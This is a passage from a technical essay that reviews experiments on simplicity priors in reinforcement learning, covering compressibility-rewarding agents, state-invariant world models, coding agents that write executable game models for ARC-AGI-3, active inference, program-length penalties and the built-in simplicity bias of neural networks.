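A different defence of short plans is that longer ones may be too hard to find. If an agent can find only short solutions, it may as well assume that a short one exists. The assumption helps if it is true, and does no harm if the agent would have failed anyway. This is reasonable for a robot that can check only a million policies one by one. But the assumption can harm agents that are able to find complicated policies by gradually improving a poor one, as happens in neural network training.

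### Policies that others can predict

The last answer is that other agents can understand and predict a simple policy. Suppose the robot regularly meets a cleaning cart in the corridor. It saves one second per meeting if it picks the better side each time instead of always keeping right. But it loses 20 seconds each time the cart guesses wrong about which side the robot will take. So keeping right is better if the flexible policy would make the cart guess wrong more than once in 20 meetings.

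Predictability is a real advantage, but it doesn't require a separate preference for simple plans. The cart is part of the environment, so a good model of it already includes its reaction to the robot's policy. Predictability can also be a handicap, since a thief can easily avoid a security robot that always patrols the same route.

People may want to understand a policy, for example so that they can check it. *BASIL* (2025) describes a method that evolves policies made of explicit rules and scores each by its average reward minus a penalty for every condition in its rules. The penalty is meant to keep the rules readable, even if that means losing some reward.

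### Rewarding compressible actions

Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, tested a preference for simple behaviour directly. Their agents lose some reward for actions that don't fit a simple sequence. In one version, the adjusted reward is

r̃ₜ = rₜ − α [log π(aₜ | sₜ) − log φ(aₜ | recent actions)],

where π is the policy and φ is a neural network that learns to predict the agent's next action from its previous ones. The constant α, usually 0.1, sets the strength of the preference. If both π and φ give an action a probability of 0.9, the agent loses nothing. If φ gives it only 0.1, the agent loses 0.1 × ln 9 = 0.22.

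Saanum and colleagues compared five algorithms:

| Algorithm | What it favours |
|---|---|
| SAC | Random actions |
| MIRACLE | Actions the agent often takes |
| RPC | Predictable sequences of states |
| SPAC (new) | Actions that φ can predict from recent ones |
| LZ-SAC (new) | Actions that add little to the length of a compressed file of recent ones |

LZ-SAC uses LZ4, an ordinary compression program that replaces repeated stretches of data with references to earlier copies. A repetitive sequence such as "left leg, right leg, left leg, right leg" therefore takes little space.

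The main experiment used eight simulated control tasks, including running, hopping, swimming and reaching, with a million steps of training and five runs per agent. In most tasks, LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC, MIRACLE and RPC, and it often ended with a higher return. At worst, it matched SAC. SPAC did especially well in two tasks, but its return was only about 75% of LZ-SAC's in the hopping and running tasks with the hopper, cheetah and walker bodies. However, SPAC's behaviour was very simple, such as holding one joint still throughout, and it got the most reward per bit of information in its actions in five of the eight tasks.

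Two checks support the explanation that compressibility caused the gain. Making SAC less random didn't close the gap. LZ-SAC also lost its advantage when Saanum and colleagues rounded the actions so coarsely that LZ4 compressed all sequences about equally well, or so finely that it couldn't compress any of them.

The evidence on noise is weaker. Saanum and colleagues added random errors to the observations in seven of the tasks, and LZ-SAC had the highest average return at every level of noise. But its performance fell to 20% of its level without noise, while SAC's fell to 17%. In an earlier version of the paper, these figures were 28% and 30%, which puts SAC slightly ahead. LZ-SAC's lead under noise may therefore come mostly from starting with a better policy. SPAC and MIRACLE lost a smaller share of their returns, but started from lower ones.

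To test how the agents cope with missing observations, the researchers let each agent see its surroundings for the first 15 actions, then generated the remaining actions from its prior alone. The learned network φ usually did best. LZ4, which had no training on the tasks, came close to it on the cheetah and walker running tasks, where an agent can keep going for a while by repeating its last few strides.

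Many of these tasks suit the prior because their solutions are repetitive. LZ-SAC also learned faster than SAC in three tasks with a robot arm, where repetition matters less. In six tasks where the agents saw only images, LZ-SAC averaged 601 points and SAC averaged 546. But SAC scored higher in the cheetah task, 396 to 307, although running is repetitive.

Saanum and colleagues therefore give good evidence that a preference for regular behaviour can speed up learning. But a short policy can produce irregular behaviour. In the hospital, following the arrows is a short policy, yet the robot's turns follow no pattern, so a strong enough penalty on irregular behaviour would make it turn left at every junction instead. The experiments provide even less evidence about world models, because SAC and the two new agents have no model that predicts the results of their actions, and a walker's strides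 can be regular even if the forces on its legs are hard to predict.

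## Experiments with learned and written world models

Other researchers have put the pressure for simplicity on an agent's world model instead of its behaviour, and compared agents with and without it.

### Actions with the same effect everywhere

*Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models* (Saanum, Dayan and Schulz, 2024) describes the Parsimonious Latent Space Model (PLSM). The PLSM favours dynamics in which an action has much the same effect in every state.

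A neural network, the encoder, turns each observation into a list of numbers z, the latent state. A second network predicts the change Δ that an action a will cause, so the predicted next state is z + Δ. The PLSM tries to keep down the mutual information

I(z; Δ | a) = H(Δ | a) − H(Δ | z, a),

where H stands for entropy. This is the number of bits that the state provides about the change when the action is already known. It is close to the measure by which the Wednesday timetable came out simpler than the steady door.

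Suppose a robot stands on a random square of a 10 × 10 floor and tries to move north. On 90 squares it moves one square, and on the ten squares along the north wall it stays where it is. If the encoder places the squares on an evenly spaced map, the robot's position on the map can change in only two ways, and the state provides 0.47 bits of information about which will happen. If the encoder instead spaces the squares so that each of the 90 moves has a different length on the map, the state provides 6.3 bits. A model using either map can be right about every square the robot has visited, but only the model with the evenly spaced map has a rule that applies to new squares.

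Mutual information is hard to calculate for neural networks, so the PLSM uses a stand-in. A third network computes another list of numbers h, the query, from the state and the action. The model then predicts the change from h and a alone, and training minimises

‖z′ − (z + Δ)‖² + β‖h‖²,

where z′ is the encoding of what the agent actually observes next. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises queries that are far from zero, which limits how much they can vary with the state. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. (An encoder that turned every observation into zeros would also make this sum zero, so each agent needs something further in its training to prevent that.)

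Saanum and colleagues added the penalty to three existing agents and changed little else.

| Agent | Tasks | Result of adding the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC, which plans with its learned model | Five simulated control tasks | Clear gains in four, but not in making a four-legged robot run |
| RePo, which learns from images | Five control tasks with random videos in the background | Considerable gains in the harder tasks, including making a one-legged robot stand and a two-legged one run |
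| SPR, which uses its model only to learn better representations | 26 Atari games | Average score up from 61.5% to 67.1% |

(An Atari score of 0% is as good as random play, and 100% is as good as a human player.)

The Atari gain depends on a single game, the driving game UpNDown, where the score rose from 93% to 260%. Without that game, the average would have fallen from about 60% to 59%. The penalty raised the score in 10 games and lowered it in 16. The results for the two agents that plan or learn in control tasks are therefore better evidence for the penalty than the Atari average.

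A plausible cause of the losses is that the penalty ignores reward and discourages the model from representing things that change independently of the agent's actions. This helps when a random video is playing in the background, but hurts in Boxing, where the opponent's movements are hard to predict and a weaker penalty gave better results. The adverts in the lobby and the cleaning cart in the corridor both change regardless of what the delivery robot does. The robot loses nothing if its model leaves out the adverts, but it will run into the cart if the model leaves that out too. An agent that also trains its model to predict values, as TD-MPC does, has some protection against this mistake.

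Other experiments tested only how well the PLSM predicted its own latent states, up to ten steps ahead, on six datasets, including scenes with nine colliding objects. The penalty improved accuracy on five of them. When the researchers added strong noise to the images in one dataset, the PLSM still predicted almost 60% of states correctly after ten steps, compared with less than 50% without the penalty. Penalising the latent state instead of the query gave much worse results, so simplifying the description of each state did not provide the same benefit as simplifying the rules for how states change.

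The exception was Pong, where the opponent's paddle moves on its own. A hybrid model, which applied the penalty to only half of the latent state, solved this problem and predicted best in both Atari games tested. Yet in the experiment with SPR, the penalty raised the agent's average score in Pong from −5.4 (a loss) to 1.1 (a narrow win). The two experiments used different kinds of model, so their results don't contradict each other, but they are another case in which prediction and play did not improve together.

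### Programs as world models

It is hard to see what a penalty has removed from a neural network. Some recent agents instead write their world models as programs, which a person can read and the agent can run.

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested such an agent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do and how to win. The percentage score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players. Experimenting in the game therefore lowers the score, and after a few moves many different programs fit what the agent has seen.

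The agent, from May 2026, is a language model that can write and run code. It keeps a Python program that predicts the next screen of the game. After each change to the program, it is supposed to run a checker that replays all the agent's recorded actions and reports any screen the program gets wrong. A controller repeatedly prompts the agent to simplify the program by replacing special cases with shared rules. The agent can use the program to plan before it acts, and a helper stops the plan as soon as the real screen differs from the predicted one.

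The agent played each of the benchmark's 25 public games once. It completed 15 games and scored 58.12% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and completed 8 and scored 41.29% with the older GPT-5.4. These scores show that the combination can work, but not how much simplification contributed.

The follow-up from July 2026, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compares four variants of a simpler agent:

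- The text variant keeps a written description of the game. It can still run small pieces of code when it wants to.
- The executable variant must also maintain a program that simulates the game and another that plans.
- The simplification variant is the same, but the controller also prompts it to simplify these programs.
- The verification variant has the simplification prompts, a fixed structure for its programs, and tools for checking them against the recorded screens.

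Each variant played the 25 public games once with each model at two levels of reasoning effort, "high" and the more thorough "xhigh". The table gives the average scores in percent.

| Model and effort | Text | Executable | Simplification | Verification | Gain from adding simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 | −2.94 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 | +8.38 |
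| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 | +7.19 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 | +3.39 |

The simplification variant did better than the executable variant in three of the four settings. The exception was the weakest setting, GPT-5.4 at high effort, where it completed fewer games but left fewer levels unsolved (88 compared with 92). One explanation for the exception is that repeatedly rewriting a program can damage it if the agent does not yet understand the game.

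With GPT-5.5, the text variant beat the executable one at both levels of effort, and adding simplification prompts to the executable variant only raised its score to about that of the text variant. The prompts may therefore have helped mainly by reducing the burden of having to maintain a program. No variant combined a written description with simplification prompts, so the study didn't test whether they would help an agent without that burden.

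The variant with verification checks came first in every setting. It also had the simplification prompts, and no variant had the checks without the prompts, so this result can't be credited to the checks or the prompts alone.

### How much the ablation can show

The simplification prompts gave the agent extra turns to think about the game, and more thinking helped every variant. The simplification variant used between 1.7 and 2.6 times as many tokens, weighted by price, as the executable variant. With GPT-5.5, raising the executable variant's effort from high to xhigh added 18.5 points to its score and used 37% more tokens, while adding simplification at high effort added 7.2 points and used 156% more. A control variant given the same number of prompts to review its programs, but not asked to simplify them, would show how much of the gain came from simplicity.

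The results also come from single runs, so one failed game can noticeably change an average. In one game, the verification variant scored 4.76 with GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort but between 47 and 100 in the other three settings. A score that low in a game the agent would otherwise have played perfectly reduces its average over 25 games by 3.8 points, which is more than the effect of simplification in two of the four settings. Even if simplification made no difference, it would still appear to help in at least three of the four settings with probability 5/16, assuming the settings were independent.

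GPT-5.5's training data may have included material about the public games, which appeared before OpenAI released the model. The harness hid the names of the games and the benchmark, but a model might still recognise a game from its screens. The benchmark's designers also describe the public games as an easier demonstration set and reserve other games for claims about generalisation.

Finally, the prompts only approximate the MDL rule. They instruct the agent to remove distinctions that the evidence doesn't require, but they don't specify how to measure a program's length or how much worse a shorter program may fit the evidence. What counts as simpler therefore depends on the language model. This may help in games that people designed, because a model trained on human writing is likely to have a vocabulary that suits them. But the study tests the effect of requesting simplicity more than it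 tests any particular simplicity prior.

Stronger models have reduced the need for these mechanisms on the public games. In a later comparison using GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text variant completed all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline and scored 95.97%. The verification variant scored 98.77% but used more than three times as many tokens. These scores leave little room for improvement on the public games, but the study did not test the agents on the benchmark's semi-private and private games.

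### Switching to a single rule

An agent can also start with many hypotheses and commit to one only when the evidence is strong. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) simulated such an agent in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*. In active inference, an agent chooses actions that it expects to reduce its uncertainty or bring about outcomes it prefers.

The agent faces three coloured balls, which it can look at only one at a time, and has to choose a colour. It knows how looking and choosing work but doesn't know the rule for the correct colour, which depends on the centre ball. If the centre ball is red, the correct colour is that of the left ball. If it is blue, the correct colour is that of the right ball, and if it is green, the correct colour is green.

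The agent considers 81 possible rules. Each rule specifies which ball is the cue and which of three positions each of the cue's three colours indicates. At first, the agent's model is an average over all 81 rules. Once the odds in favour of the best rule pass e¹⁶, or about nine million to one, the agent drops the others and plans with that rule alone. Friston and colleagues call this step Occam's razor.

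All 81 rules start with equal weight, so the agent has no preference for shorter ones. Most of the simplification comes from the researchers' choice of which rules to include. The game has 432 combinations of colours, gaze and choice, so there are 2⁴³² ways to mark them as correct or incorrect. Restricting the agent to 81 rules of one form makes the problem easy to learn, but only because the true rule is among them.

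In 64 simulated games, the agent took 19.4 rounds on average to settle on a rule. After finding the true rule, it stopped making wrong choices. But it also began trying to answer correctly at that point, having previously chosen colours only for the information they would provide. The improvement comes partly from this change of aim, so it doesn't measure what the agent gained by dropping the other rules.

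The comparison runs don't measure the effect of the switch either, because they remove the agent's curiosity and keep the switch. Without the drive to learn about rules and their details, the agent took 28.5 rounds on average, and its score (correct minus incorrect choices) fell from 150 to 89. Without any drive to gain information, it failed to find the rule in about half of the games. These results support the value of exploration. A test of the switch would compare the agent with one that had the same curiosity and aims but kept averaging over the rules.

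In one of the 64 games, the agent switched to the wrong rule after six rounds. This should almost never happen if its odds of nine million to one were accurate. The agent calculates these odds with an approximate method, which probably overstated the evidence. Friston and colleagues also mention that giving the selected rule a very high weight can suppress further exploration. That would make a wrong switch hard to undo, as with the robot that never tries the north corridor again.

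### Penalising the length of an explanation

In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalize the length of the programs that a neural network, the Neural Theorizer (NEO), uses to explain its observations. Their results concern only prediction, since NEO never chooses actions to get a reward.

NEO trains on pairs of observations, before and after some change. In the simplest test, an object on a 10 × 10 grid has moved one to three times, up, down, left or right, but NEO sees only where it started and where it ended. NEO has to invent a set of symbols, learn what each symbol does, and explain every pair by a sequence of them. If ℓₖ is the error after k steps of the explanation, it selects the length k that minimises

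λᵏ × ℓₖ.

With λ = 1.2, for example, an extra step is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than a sixth.

Baek and colleagues test an explanation by applying it to a new starting position. In the hardest version of the grid test, NEO trained on about a third of the possible short combinations of moves. Its explanations transferred correctly in 93.3% of cases with new combinations and 84.5% of cases with longer sequences of four to eight moves. A network that had to explain each pair with a single symbol was right in 98.3% of cases with familiar combinations and in none with new ones.

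A strong length penalty pushes NEO towards the same failure. When Baek and colleagues set λ to 1.2, NEO recovered only 21% of the basic moves, and its success with new combinations fell to 16%. At 0.8, which by the formula favours longer explanations, NEO still recovered all the basic moves and was right in 74.8% of cases with longer sequences. The experiment therefore shows clearly that too strong a penalty does harm, but gives much less support to the idea that NEO needs a mild one.

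The penalty does harm because it counts the steps in an explanation but not the size of the vocabulary. One to three moves on the grid can shift an object in 24 different ways, not counting a return to its starting place. With 24 symbols, NEO could explain each of these shifts in one step, but it would have no symbol for a shift of four squares. With four symbols, it needs up to three steps for the same shifts, but it can explain shifts of any length. A full MDL score would include the bits needed to describe what each symbol does, so the 20 extra symbols would increase the penalty.

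A learner with good building blocks must also find the right way to combine them. In another test, NEO had to discover that one number came from another by repeated multiplication by 2, 3, 5 or 7. In the hardest version, its first explanation transferred correctly to sequences longer than those in training in only 3.8% of cases. When NEO sampled 1,024 explanations and chose among those that fitted, the figure rose to 52.4%.

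### The built-in bias of neural networks

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions even without an explicit penalty for complexity. Most learned world models are neural networks, so they start with something like a simplicity prior. The evidence about this bias also concerns only prediction.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that classify strings of seven binary digits. There are 128 such strings, so there are 2¹²⁸ ways to sort them into two classes. A network with random weights computes simple functions far more often than complicated ones. They used these frequencies as a prior, and made the bias toward simplicity weaker or stronger by changing how widely the random weights varied. By combining the prior with how well each function fitted the data, they accurately predicted which functions the networks would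 learn in ordinary training.

They attribute the success of neural networks to structured data together with a simplicity bias of a particular strength. Suppose there are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. If the prior gives each of them a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity has roughly the same total weight, and the data can determine which level is favored. If the weights fell much more slowly, the complicated functions that fit the training data would outweigh the simple ones because there are so many more of them, and the network would usually learn one that fails on new cases.

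This bias doesn't suit every task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, altered it by changing the activation function, the formula that each unit of a network applies to its input. They used a learning procedure to search for the best activation function for each task. For classifying images, it found functions close to the standard ones. It found functions that favour more complicated solutions and perform better for data in tables, for predicting numerical values, for some algorithmic tasks, and for tasks in which a simple shortcut fits the training data but fails later.

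The robot's log is a table with columns for weekdays, weather and the cleaners' rota. A network that favours smooth, gradual patterns may be slow to learn from it that the door is shut on Wednesdays but open on Tuesdays and Thursdays. The timetable is short when written in the robot's own language, but the patterns that are short in that language aren't necessarily the ones a network favours.

Critics of the simplicity explanation objected in 2026 that nobody has proved a link between this kind of simplicity and generalisation.

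Part of the link has a proof. The Occam bound holds for any prior fixed in advance, including the one that a network's random weights define, with −log₂ of a function's prior probability in place of its length. But the bound would hold equally for a network that gave high probability to convoluted functions. It also doesn't show that any function with high prior probability will fit the data, which depends on the task.
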